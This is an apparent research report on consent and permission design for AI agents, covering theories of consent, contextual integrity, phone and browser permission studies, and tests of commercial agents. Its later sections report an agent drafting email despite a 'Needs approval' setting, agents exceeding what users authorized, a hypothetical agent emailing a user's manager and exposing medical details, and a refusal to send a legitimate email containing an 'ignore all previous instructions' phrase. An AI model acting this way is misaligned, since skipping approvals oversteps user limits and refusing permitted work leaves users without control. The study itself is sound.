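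3. The evidence that Y would have after making the inquiries Y ought to make also sufficiently supports that interpretation.

Evidence is reliable if both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on what the person meant. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what the recipient knows about the person. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the recipient misunderstood what the person meant.

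Suppose Ana's agent drafts its first email to a dentist and shows a runtime prompt offering "Allow once" and "Allow always". She clicks "Allow always" because she doesn't want to approve a separate email to every dentist in town. The table compares this prompt with two others whose wording is more explicit.

| Prompt, and what Ana thinks it covers | What the agent then does | Mental account | Communication account | Evidential account |
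|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow always", below a draft to a dentist. She thinks it covers dentists. | Writes to another dentist | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The same prompt and belief | Writes to her manager | Not permitted | Not permitted | Probably not permitted |
| "Always send any email to anyone". She misses the last two words and thinks it covers dentists. | Writes to her manager | Not permitted | Not permitted | Probably permitted |
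| "Always send email to dentists". She thinks it covers all her mail. | Writes to her sister anyway, asking for a lift | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

All three accounts suggest that a vague prompt doesn't authorize the message to the manager. This is least certain under the evidential account, since the company could say that "always" means always. But the word refers to time and doesn't specify who may receive a message or what it may contain. Manson makes a similar point about a woman who says yes when a man asks to kiss her. She never set a time limit, but shared background knowledge implied one, so he can't rely on her answer if he leaves and comes back twenty years later. People have had little time to develop shared expectations about agents, so they have less background knowledge to fill the gaps in a short prompt.

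The accounts disagree when Ana misreads explicit wording. On the mental account, the message to her manager wrongs her, though the company may not be to blame. On Dougherty's account, the message probably doesn't wrong her, at least not for lack of consent, because she clicked a button whose public meaning covered sending it.

The communication account is hard to apply to software because it depends on someone understanding what the person meant, and usually nobody at the company looks at Ana's click. A program stores it as a setting, and the company decided what the setting would cover before she saw it. It is unclear whose understanding the account could refer to, unless the model's own interpretation of her counts.

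The evidential account avoids this problem, because Ana and the company can both refer to the wording on the screen. The company writes that wording, but Dougherty's conditions give Ana some protection if it tries to widen the scope of her consent by adding a few words. If the company knows from its own testing that most users take the button to cover only the current task, that knowledge is evidence about what Ana meant. If it hasn't tested the prompt, it may still have a duty to find out what she meant, and the agent can often do that by asking her.

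Ichikawa objects that Dougherty confuses what a person consented to with how carefully others must check. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether he understood. On Dougherty's principle, the patient's consent doesn't cover the biopsy. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and concludes that he did understand, his consent now covers it, even though he has done nothing more. Ichikawa finds this strange, and would say that the patient had consented all along but the doctor had a separate duty to check. If Ana did mean to cover messages to her manager but the agent had no good evidence of it, both views imply that the agent should have asked her. They differ on whether the message it sent was unauthorized, as Dougherty's view implies, or authorized but careless on the part of the agent's company, as Ichikawa's does.

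Woodard worries about how people would apply the principle in practice. They have to weigh conventions, personal history, stakes and the effort of investigating, and those who disagree about consent will probably disagree about these too. An agent can at least search years of Ana's messages for evidence of what she would want, but the dispute is often about whether it interprets her correctly.

### Broad and dynamic consent

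Medical researchers have faced a version of Ana's problem in running biobanks, which store blood and other samples for studies that nobody has designed yet. Donors can't consent to each study when they give the sample, so many biobanks ask for broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a whole category of use, such as medical research.

Manson sees nothing suspicious about broad permission itself. If a customer asks for five red apples, the shopkeeper may choose any five red ones, but not green ones. Manson calls this kind of permission "open-but-bounded". A donor who consents to research doesn't know which studies will use her sample, but she hasn't permitted the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police or an insurer. Manson adds that *informed* consent is harder to reconcile with broad permission, because the medical doctrine calls for specific information about specific acts.

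Consent to research is open-ended, but people have some idea of what research excludes. An instruction such as "Write to any dentist about a visit next week" is also open but bounded. Clicking "Allow always" is just as open, but its boundary is much harder to find. A general agent has no purpose comparable to research, so any limit on the permission has to come from the task or the wording of the prompt.

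The donor also has protection that Ana lacks. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) point out in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that in medicine, reviewers must approve unusual or risky research before anyone asks a patient to sign, so the signature is "not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". Google reviews developers who request sensitive scopes, but nobody reviews the tasks an agent may later carry out with that access. O'Neill also accepts generic consent for later studies that use anonymous data, given proper safeguards. A biobank can remove a donor's name from a sample, but an agent has to use Ana's name when it writes to her manager.

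People judging someone else's consent seem to accept it even when the person received only broad information. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 220 participants rated the consent of a woman named Jane, who donated eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, her consent scored 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. Participants thus thought broad consent was valid, but less clearly so than specific consent. However, they were judging a donation with a known purpose, and might be less willing to accept broad consent for an agent with access to a bank account.

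Dynamic consent replaces the single decision with a continuing one, typically through a website where donors learn about new studies and change what they allow. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024) credits interactive models with letting people tailor and update their consent, but warns that a website's design can nudge them and that they can choose only among the options it offers. The paper also criticizes these models for including little about what recipients owe the donor and hardly anything about revoking consent. Ana faces much the same limits when she chooses among the scopes her mail company has defined.

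O'Neill proposes two tests that suit both biobanks and agents. People should be able to get more information whenever they want it, so they can check that nobody is deceiving them, and they should be able to withdraw consent easily, so they can check that nobody is coercing them. An agent product could meet the first test by letting Ana open a fuller explanation from the prompt. The second is harder to meet because, although she can disconnect her mail at any time, she can't take back a message her manager has read, just as O'Neill's patient can't have his appendix put back.

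Withdrawing consent becomes even less reliable when an agent involves other companies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. In one example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. If the user revokes consent partway through, a second agent that has taken over part of the task may continue without receiving the revocation. These are the experts' judgments about what could go wrong, and the workshop did not measure how often it does.

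The comparison with biobanks is also limited because agents face decisions much more often. A biobank might contact its donors about a few new studies a year, whereas an agent can reach a dozen decisions in an afternoon. If the agent asked Ana about each one, she would formally have more control, but she would soon be clicking "Allow" without reading.

### The case against relying on consent

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) uses "privacy self-management" to mean the legal approach that gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Under this approach, their consent makes nearly any use legitimate. The dilemma is that such consent is often not meaningful, but the obvious alternative, letting the state decide, gives people even less choice. Solove also argues that people should assess privacy costs cumulatively. Ana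 might have a good reason for each of her connections without considering what an agent could do with all of them together.

Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) is more critical, describing most privacy consent as a fiction. Treating silence as agreement doesn't show what people want. Asking for express consent is better, but it produces more requests than anyone can consider, and even experts can't fully predict what algorithms will do with personal data. Solove would keep consent but let it grant only a weak licence, subject to four duties: obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, be loyal, and avoid unreasonable risk. Under this licence, Ana's agent could search her mail for her old dentist's address, but the message to her manager would probably thwart her reasonable expectations, even though she had clicked "Allow always".

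Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in notices. A simple notice leaves out details people need to understand what will happen to their information, but a notice that included them would confuse even sophisticated readers. The permission "send email" on a consent screen is easy to read but gives users little idea of what an agent might send, while a list of every kind of message it might write would be too long for most people to finish.

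They add that people can't be told in advance about valuable uses of their data that nobody has thought of yet. This is especially true of agents. When Ana connected her mail, nobody could have listed the message to her manager, because the agent came up with it later.

O'Neill's layered information partly answers the paradox. A short notice with more detail behind it lets each reader decide how much she needs, so the company doesn't have to choose one length for everyone. But even a layered notice can't describe decisions the agent hasn't made yet.

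Another reply is that the sceptics ask too much of consent. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than full understanding, which they think patients often achieve. Manson goes further and calls "fully informed" consent nonsense, since someone who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the standard of autonomous authorization in clinical research. As its title suggests, it focuses on whether the parties dealt fairly with each other.

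These replies show that Ana's ignorance doesn't by itself invalidate her consent, but not that her consent covered the message. The camera's owner knows roughly what people do with cameras and can expect the borrower not to photograph her diary and send it to her colleagues.

Solove's argument about scale is also less relevant to connecting accounts than to approving what the agent does afterward. Solove limits it to privacy consent, and much of it concerns the thousands of organizations that collect a person's data in passing. Ana deliberately connects a few accounts to get something done, so she has a better chance of thinking about each one. The scale problem returns once the agent starts work, because every email or payment could become another request for approval.

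### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's view that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Whether it fits depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent. Consent is one possible term, and others include confidentiality, as between a patient and a doctor, and legal compulsion, as when an employer reports wages to the tax office.

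Under contextual integrity, the agent was wrong to put Ana's biopsy in her shared calendar, whatever the consent screens covered. The clinic shares that medical information with her in confidence, and the agent passed it to people at her workplace. Someone who looked only at Ana's clicks might miss this.

A flow of information can also be proper without consent. O'Neill notes that patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without asking the relatives first, and that medicine could hardly work otherwise. The norms of medical care allow this, although a strict consent rule would forbid it.

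The view also covers people who never clicked anything. If a friend writes to Ana in confidence about a divorce, Ana can let an agent read her mailbox, but she can't waive any duty the agent's company may owe the friend. Manson observes that a person's consent can typically waive only duties owed to that person. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a wider effect, the "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people disclose enough about themselves for a company to infer the same things about others who resemble them. Target, for example, studied purchases by customers who had joined its baby registry and used the patterns to guess which other customers were pregnant. Those customers could not have prevented this by refusing consent, because Target didn't need it.

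Contextual integrity depends on norms, and agents make these harder to identify. One instruction from Ana may move information between her doctor, her employer and a shop, each with different expectations. Jenkins and colleagues report disagreement about what to do. Some argued for discarding the theory because no settled norms exist yet for what agents do. Others thought the basic idea was sound but wanted new ways of applying it. The biopsy entry supports the second group, since medical confidentiality is an old norm and the agent broke it in an ordinary way. The applicable norm is less obvious when an agent remembers a detail from Ana's dispute with her landlord and uses it months later to choose her a flat.

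The theory also covers only information. If the agent pays a $40 deposit to a dentist Ana would never have chosen, it may have shared her details only with proper recipients and on proper terms, but whether it wronged her still depends on what she permitted it to buy.

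## What did phones and browsers show about asking for permission?

Whether people read a permission screen before they tap "Allow" is an empirical question. Phone and browser makers have shown people these screens since the late 2000s, and both they and outside researchers have measured how people respond. When the results were bad, the makers often changed the design, so there are figures for several ways of asking. Most people who connect an agent probably also learned what "Allow" means from these screens.

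### Lists at installation

Early Android apps requested all their permissions at once. After tapping "Download" in Google's store, a user saw a final page listing what the app would be able to do, such as read her contacts or send text messages. She could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Google didn't review apps at the time, so it relied on this page to warn people about apps that requested too much access.

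In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, published what they believed were the first figures on whether Android's permission warning worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. The interviewers didn't mention security to these 25, so that nobody would read the permissions just to please them. They asked each person to find a coupon app, noted what the person looked at, and then asked what had been on the previous page. Of the 24 people whose results counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 hadn't looked but knew the list was there, and 10 had never noticed it. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

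The survey also showed people three permissions and asked what each one allowed. Only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But some mistakes were serious. Android displayed the permission to place phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people understood that it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people read the heading and guessed the rest.

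Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so people could learn very little about an app from seeing one.

Still, one in five interviewees could describe an installation they had cancelled because of the permissions listed. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, since 71% of survey respondents said they had read reviews before their last installation. That hope depends on an app doing much the same thing for everyone who installs it. A reviewer can warn that a flashlight app reads contacts, but her experience with an agent is weaker evidence of what it will do with someone else's mailbox and instructions.

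### Asking at first use

Apple's iPhones instead showed a prompt the first time an app tried to use something sensitive, such as the user's location. Android switched to prompts during use with version 6.0 in 2015. A person who has just tapped "restaurants near me" can see why the app is requesting her location. She couldn't have seen the reason from a list of permissions at installation.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested how well either design matched what people wanted. They lent 36 people modified Android phones for a week. The phones recorded every time an app used a permission, and sometimes saved a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants reviewed their screenshots, learned what the app had been doing at that moment, and said whether they would have stopped it.

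The 36 participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they judged, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. People might block less in real life, because in this exercise blocking a request didn't stop any app from working. Still, Android's rules treated every one of these requests as already approved by the user at installation.

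The phones' records also showed a weakness in first-use prompts. Apps made three quarters of all requests while they were out of sight and the user had no sign that they were running, and 60% of all requests while the screen was off. Someone who allows location access while looking at a map therefore also lets the app read their location at night, in other places and for other purposes. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that a person may grant the first request because it is appropriate and later be surprised by how the app uses the same permission. Ana was also responding to an appropriate first request when she clicked "Allow always" below a sensible email to a dentist.

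Asking every time would not have solved the problem. Apps used the 12 sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for each participant, and nobody could answer a prompt every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and others later used software to predict people's answers from their earlier decisions and the circumstances of each request. This reduced unexpected access by 75%, according to *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024). An agent could use similar predictions to decide when to interrupt its user, but they would be harder to make because two emails sent under the same permission can differ far more than two location readings.

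### Location and camera prompts in browsers

Websites have no installation step, and visitors often leave within a minute and never return. A developer can make the browser show a permission prompt at any time, even while the page is loading. In Chrome on a computer, the prompt appears below the address bar, and the visitor can allow the request, deny it, close the prompt, or ignore it.

Harbach, who works at Google, analyzed 28 days of records from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. He separated prompts that followed a click or other action on the page within five seconds from those that didn't:

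| Permission | Allowed, no action first | Allowed, after an action | Denied, no action first | Denied, after an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% | 10.2% | 12.7% |

In all other cases, people closed or ignored the prompt. Most people allow camera access, presumably because they came to the site to join a video call. Few allow location access, though three times as many do when they have just done something on the page. Developers showed 84% of these prompts without waiting for any such action.

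Harbach questioned 25,706 Chrome users immediately after they had responded to a permission prompt. Those who had clicked before the prompt appeared were more likely to grant permission, but the click made no substantial difference to how certain they were about why the site was asking, how easily they decided, or whether they saw a benefit for themselves. An agent company that judged its prompts by how many people approve them could therefore mistake more approvals for better decisions.

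*Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, a study of more than 770,000 web pages, found explanations of permission requests on about 85,000 of them. Harbach reports that Cao and colleagues found Android users refused requests half as often when the app gave a reason. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the reason helped people understand the request or merely sounded good. That difference matters more for an agent, because it can write a new reason for every request and tailor it to the person reading.

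People may also not know who is asking for permission. Harbach and Johnson (2026) found that Chrome users correctly identified where part of the interface came from in only 53% of cases on phones and 55% on computers. If people have this much trouble telling a browser's screen from a website's, Ana may well confuse her mail company's consent screen with the agent product's own approval prompt. She could then switch the agent to "Always ask" and wrongly believe this reduced its access to her mail.

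### Notifications

Permission to send notifications mostly gives a site access to a person's attention. It lets the site put messages on her screen when she doesn't have the site open, but it doesn't give the site her photos or location. This makes notification permission the closest precedent on the web for a permission to influence someone.

Websites constantly asked for permission to send notifications, and users rarely agreed. Mozilla reported in 2019 that Firefox had shown 1.45 billion notification prompts in one month of 2018, and that users had accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6%. They clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times. In the test version of Firefox, almost 19% of the prompts led the visitor to leave the site immediately.

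Mozilla then experimented with allowing the prompt only after the visitor had clicked, tapped or pressed a key. In an early test version, people accepted 52% of the prompts they saw for the first time. The acceptance rate rose because the rule removed most of the prompts that people would have refused, as Mozilla intended. Mozilla's *Upcoming notification permission changes in Firefox 72* (2019) announced the rule for all users, and since then a site that asks before the visitor has done so has produced only a small icon in the address bar. Mozilla also replaced "Not Now" with "Never" after finding that people who had put off a decision seldom accepted later.

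Google had similar figures for Chrome. Notifications made up 74% of all the permission prompts Chrome showed in March 2020, and people granted 10% of these notification requests on computers and 21% on Android phones, according to Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*. On a computer, people could keep reading with the prompt open, but on a phone they had to choose a button before they could continue. Some of the extra approvals on phones probably came from people who just wanted to get back to the page. A runtime prompt from an agent resembles the phone version, because the task often can't continue until the user answers.

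Google's remedy was a quieter prompt, a crossed-out bell that people could click if they wanted notifications or ignore if they didn't. Chrome used it automatically for people who repeatedly refused notifications and on sites where most visitors refused them. In a test with more than 40 million users, Bilogrevic and colleagues found that it reduced unnecessary responses to prompts by up to 30%, while acceptance fell by less than 5%. Apparently, a person's past refusals, combined with other people's, were a good way to predict which prompts weren't worth showing.

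Google went further in *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026). It announced that from version 155, Chrome on Android phones would show a notification prompt that doesn't block the page and disappears by itself. A visitor who ignores it has made no decision, and can subscribe later from the site's settings. Google says people understand the new prompt about as well as the old one.

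### Permissions that end

All these designs concern the moment of asking. A separate set of changes shortened how long the answer lasts.

Both major phone systems let people allow location access once, and some browsers offer something similar. Safari remembers a decision about location for at most one day, according to Harbach, and then the site has to ask again. One-time permission suits people who are still making up their minds. web.dev's *Web permissions best practices*, Google's advice to developers, notes that visitors to an unfamiliar site may allow access for a single visit first. One-time permission also prevents some of the surprises that Wijesekera's participants described, because the app can't keep using the permission after the situation in which it made sense has ended.

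Permissions can also expire when they go unused. In 2023, Chrome began removing camera, location and other permissions from sites that users no longer visited. It later extended this to notifications because people interact with fewer than 1% of those they receive, according to Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. Chrome notifies users of the permissions it removes, and they can restore them. This helps people who would never review permissions themselves, for example by checking which apps are linked to their Google accounts.

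By August 2026, Chrome also withdrew notification permission from sites that repeatedly triggered warnings about suspicious notifications, and Google's servers limited disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute. These and other measures had cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026 alone, according to Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*. Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026) reports that an "Unsubscribe" button on notifications had earlier reduced their volume by 30% on supported Pixel phones. The button works partly because it appears when the person is annoyed. An agent product could similarly place a "Stop doing this" button next to each message the agent has sent.

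Automatically removing unused permissions would require a different test for agents. Chrome can treat a site as abandoned when the person stops visiting it. But an agent may keep checking a mailbox every hour for a user who forgot about the connection months ago, so the mail company's records would show heavy use. The agent product would have to track when the user last gave an instruction that needed the mailbox, because the mail company can't see those instructions.

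Google capped notifications at a set number of messages per minute, years after the notification permission first appeared. It set the cap on the server without asking users. OAuth scopes lack this kind of limit.

### When the action is the permission

A person who presses a camera button has already shown that she wants a photo, so a phone prompt for camera access is redundant. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that pressing the button should itself grant the permission.

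The difficulty is that an app could draw a button, or pretend that someone had pressed it. In their design, the app therefore leaves a space on its screen, and a trusted part of the operating system puts the button there. Taking a photo works like this:

1. The app requests a camera button at a certain place on its screen.
2. The system draws the button. The app can't change its appearance beyond a few options such as color and size, or cover any part of it.
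3. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't slip it under a finger that is about to tap something else.
4. The user presses it. The system accepts only real input from the screen, mouse or keyboard.
5. The system takes the photo and hands that one photo to the app. The app never gets control of the camera and can't save the permission for later.

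The same method works for files. The user picks a document in a window that the system controls, and the app receives only that document. The coursework app Canvas would have needed only this.

The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps to see how many could work this way. Of the 143 uses of sensitive resources they found, 62% directly followed something the user did. Only five of the apps would need permanent access if Android added a few features, such as a button for setting up scheduled access. Android nevertheless gave every app permanent access to everything on the app's list.

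Chrome adopted part of this idea in 2026. Since version 144, released in January, it has let sites include a location button that the browser draws and controls, according to Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). The browser checks that the button's text is legible and that the button isn't transparent. Version 151 added a button for the camera and microphone together, and Chrome Platform Status' *Capability elements* lists separate ones for each. In Roesner's design, pressing the button would grant the permission, but Chrome still shows a prompt before granting a new one. That prompt now follows a press on a button whose label the browser controls.

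Companies that tried the buttons liked the results. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) reports that at Cisco, only about 10% of people who had first refused camera or microphone access managed to grant it later through the old prompts, compared with over 65% with the new button. These figures measure how often a site gets access, not whether people are glad they granted it. On a video call they probably are, since someone who blocked her microphone by accident wants to be heard. But if an agent made it just as easy to reverse a refusal to let it spend money, people could grant permission and regret it.

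### One person's click and other people's data

Facebook's platform for outside apps had a different fault. Until 2015, an app could ask a user for information about her friends as well as herself, such as their birthdays, home towns and the pages they liked. The friends saw no prompt, so no improvement to the user's own screen could have fixed this. Friends could limit what other people's apps took only by finding and changing a separate privacy setting.

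Roesner and colleagues wrote that Facebook, like Android, showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app and gave the app permanent access once they agreed. Users paid the list little attention. When King and colleagues asked people who had just opened their research app on Facebook whether they had noticed its permission dialog, only a minority said yes. Felt and colleagues point out that these people knew a privacy researcher had made the app and may have been less careful than usual.

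Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook estimated that the app may have collected information on up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each person who installed it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and the transfer became a public scandal in March 2018.

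By then, Facebook had closed the route he used. It announced in 2014 that apps would no longer get data about a user's friends unless the friends used the app too, and gave existing apps until spring 2015 to comply. After the scandal, it said it would cut off apps that a person hadn't used for three months, and would give apps only a name, profile photo and email address at sign-in unless Facebook had approved them for more. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion over its privacy practices. None of these measures could recover the data that app developers had already copied.

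The Facebook case goes further than Barocas and Nissenbaum's "tyranny of the minority", because users handed over their friends' information and no company had to infer it. An agent with access to Ana's mailbox is in much the same position as Kogan's app, since most of what it can read came from other people. Facebook could fix its platform by no longer letting apps request friends' data, and most apps kept working. A mail company can't do this, because a mailbox without other people's messages would be useless for almost everything Ana wants done.

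### What changes with an agent

Some of this experience applies to agents with little change. People don't read long lists, and they stop reading short ones that appear too often. They also often don't notice that a permission given for one situation covers others. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends separate permissions for background use and for use that follows a user's action. This would be easy to apply to an agent, which could use Ana's calendar freely while she is talking to it but need another permission to change it overnight.

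Other solutions relied on permissions having a fixed meaning. Felt and others sorted Android's permissions by how much harm they could do, and concluded that the phone could grant most of them automatically and needed prompts for only 16%. One classification worked for every app because reading a phone's location means the same thing in a weather app as in a game. But an agent with the `gmail.send` permission may use it to confirm a dentist appointment and then to resign from the user's job. It still makes sense to ask only about serious or irreversible acts, but software would have to judge each message as the agent writes it, and would sometimes get it wrong.

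Roesner's buttons run into a similar problem. The developer of a camera app knows that people will want to take photos, so she knows where to put the button. Nobody can lay out buttons in advance for everything an agent might do, and the user often isn't there to press them. Roesner and colleagues acknowledged that access without a user's action was the hard case for their design. Such access was rare among phone apps in 2011, but it is normal for an agent that works while its user sleeps. The method remains useful at the end of a task, when the details are known. A payment company could display a button labeled "Pay $25 to this dentist", and Ana would authorize only that payment by pressing it.

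Browsers could also treat silence as a refusal more safely than an agent can. Most websites work without notifications, so a visitor who ignores the prompt loses nothing and the site gets no access. If Ana ignores her agent's question, the dentist may give the slot to someone else. She therefore has a reason to grant more access than she'd like so that she won't be asked, and the agent's company has a reason to let her.

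In *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, Chromium, the project behind Chrome, quotes the researcher Ka-Ping Yee's definition of security: a system is secure for a user if nothing in it can do more than she believes it can. One of Roesner's surveys tested such a belief by describing an app that sends a text message whenever the user misses a call, then asking 186 people when the app was able to send messages. Sixty-two percent said only after a missed call, but Android let the app send them at any time. These people had assumed that the permission covered only what the app's task required.

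## What do today's agents ask, and what does "Allow always" cover?

Agent products mostly ask for permission in the same few ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. In 16 of them, people could configure what the agent could reach, in 15 the agent asked for approval while it worked, and in 14 people could set rules beforehand. A single approval can cover one message or every message from then on, and these counts don't show which. Many people will probably assume an approval covers less than it does, as most people in Roesner's survey did about the app that sent text messages.

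### ChatGPT's settings

OpenAI offers up to four settings for an app connected to ChatGPT, depending on the account and the app. The last column shows how each setting applies to the message Ana's agent wrote to her manager.

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking | The message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Ana gets a prompt |
| Allow read actions | Reads | Ana gets a prompt |
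| Allow low-risk actions | Anything that counts as low-risk | Ana probably gets a prompt, or ChatGPT refuses |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports | Goes out, unless a safety check stops it |

An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and making a purchase. Felt and others similarly recommended that phones interrupt people only for acts that could do real harm. But an action's risk is a poor guide to whether the user asked for it. By this test, emailing a dentist, which Ana asked for, is about as risky as emailing her manager, which she didn't, so she gets a prompt for both. After approving six emails to dentists in a row, she has a good reason to pick "Allow all actions".

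Ana may be able to do nearly the same thing from the prompt. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. She can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, click "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT take supported actions in future without asking again.

OpenAI offers "Always allow" only for personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected, and not for actions that need additional safety review. "Allow all actions" isn't in the standard account-wide menu, so users must turn it on for a particular app or account.

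None of the four settings lets Ana specify a recipient, a spending limit or an end date. If she switches back to "Always ask", the prompts return, but the provider grant stays in place. Similarly, if a company administrator blocks ChatGPT's direct actions in an app, ChatGPT may still be able to retrieve information from data it has synced.

### Muse and dots

Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and a separate program called Sentinel inspects whatever is about to leave that machine. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorizes the action. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Meta also says that Muse asks the user before sensitive actions, such as sending mail or buying something, and keeps a record of what it did. Users can set how much access each connected app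 gets, and purchases go through a single-use card number. Meta was already advertising approval before messages and spending while Muse was in closed testing, when Android Authority found it in the screenshots of an App Store listing.

A separate checker helps if a malicious web page misleads the model, because the model can't approve its own actions. It helps much less if the user granted too broad a permission. Once she has clicked "Allow always", Sentinel can match the message to a policy and let it through.

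Dots also run on their own cloud computers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes controls that mostly concern data. Users can turn off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, and can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete their personal information. Turning off sharing doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received, just as disconnecting an app doesn't delete old chats. These controls affect what a dot knows about Ana but don't determine whom it may write to.

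### Testing five agents

Company descriptions explain how permissions are supposed to work. Franziska Roesner, who led the 2012 work on camera buttons drawn by the operating system, has since helped test how they work in practice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Two were the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, with a Gmail account connected. Claude Cowork and Codex work on files on the user's own computer. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a browser on a remote machine. (The paper also surveys 21 research systems, many of which attempt finer limits than any of these products.)

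They put each agent through the same steps:

1. Set up the agent in a clean environment, with an account created for the purpose.
2. Search the menus for permission settings.
3. Grant a little access, such as a test mailbox or one folder. Agent mode had no permissions to grant.
4. Give the agent a task that this access should allow, such as drafting and sending an email.
5. Repeat the task in a fresh session under each available setting.
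6. Revoke the access, then check whether the agent now fails and whether the menus show the change.

The final step is easy to skip, but without it a researcher would have to trust the settings page.

Four of the five agents let users choose from a short list of fixed options, much like a phone does. None let users write a rule in their own words or build one, so Ana couldn't have limited any of them to writing to dentists.

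ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings, never gave them a chance to approve or deny an action, and opened Gmail without asking. A user who had learned from chat mode that ChatGPT always asks would have been wrong about agent mode.

Claude had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The researchers found in the browser's log that the product had marked the call as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model sometimes reviews actions under this setting without notifying the user, and that the user can avoid this only by blocking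 the tool or revoking its access. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

Writing a draft is among the least harmful things an agent can do with a mailbox, and the researchers had asked for an email, so the inference was probably correct. The log also doesn't show why the product skipped the approval. Claude's explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason for its behavior without knowing the cause. Still, someone who selects "Needs approval" will expect a prompt every time. If she doesn't get one for a draft, she can't tell which other actions will go ahead without one.

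Codex had a similar reviewer, but it was a labeled setting that was off by default. Users could turn it on or off at any time, but only for all tools in a session at once. In ChatGPT's chat mode, a model seemed to make the rules stricter. The researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email that was worded like a prompt injection and began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. It refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. Refusing an action is safer than approving one on the user's behalf, but a user who really wants to send such an email still has no say in the decision.

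Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't withdraw that permission. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when she reopened it, contrary to what the product's warning suggested. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were the computer's file controls, where those existed, and uninstalling the app.

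Michael and Roesner say commercial agents either prompt so often that people are likely to stop paying attention, or leave decisions to a model that users can barely see or control. But they credit these products with letting people change most settings later, which few of the research systems allow. They tested only five agents from two companies and couldn't look inside any of them. An agent that relies on a model to judge permissions may also behave differently if tested again.

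A larger review by Zhang and Wang, published at a conference in April 2026, covered 18 web agents and came to similar conclusions. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang found that permissions weren't granular enough and that ways of revoking access were deceptive or missing. They also found that systems often allowed more than users had authorized while interacting with the agent. For example, a user may see a question about one email while the product records permission to send mail.

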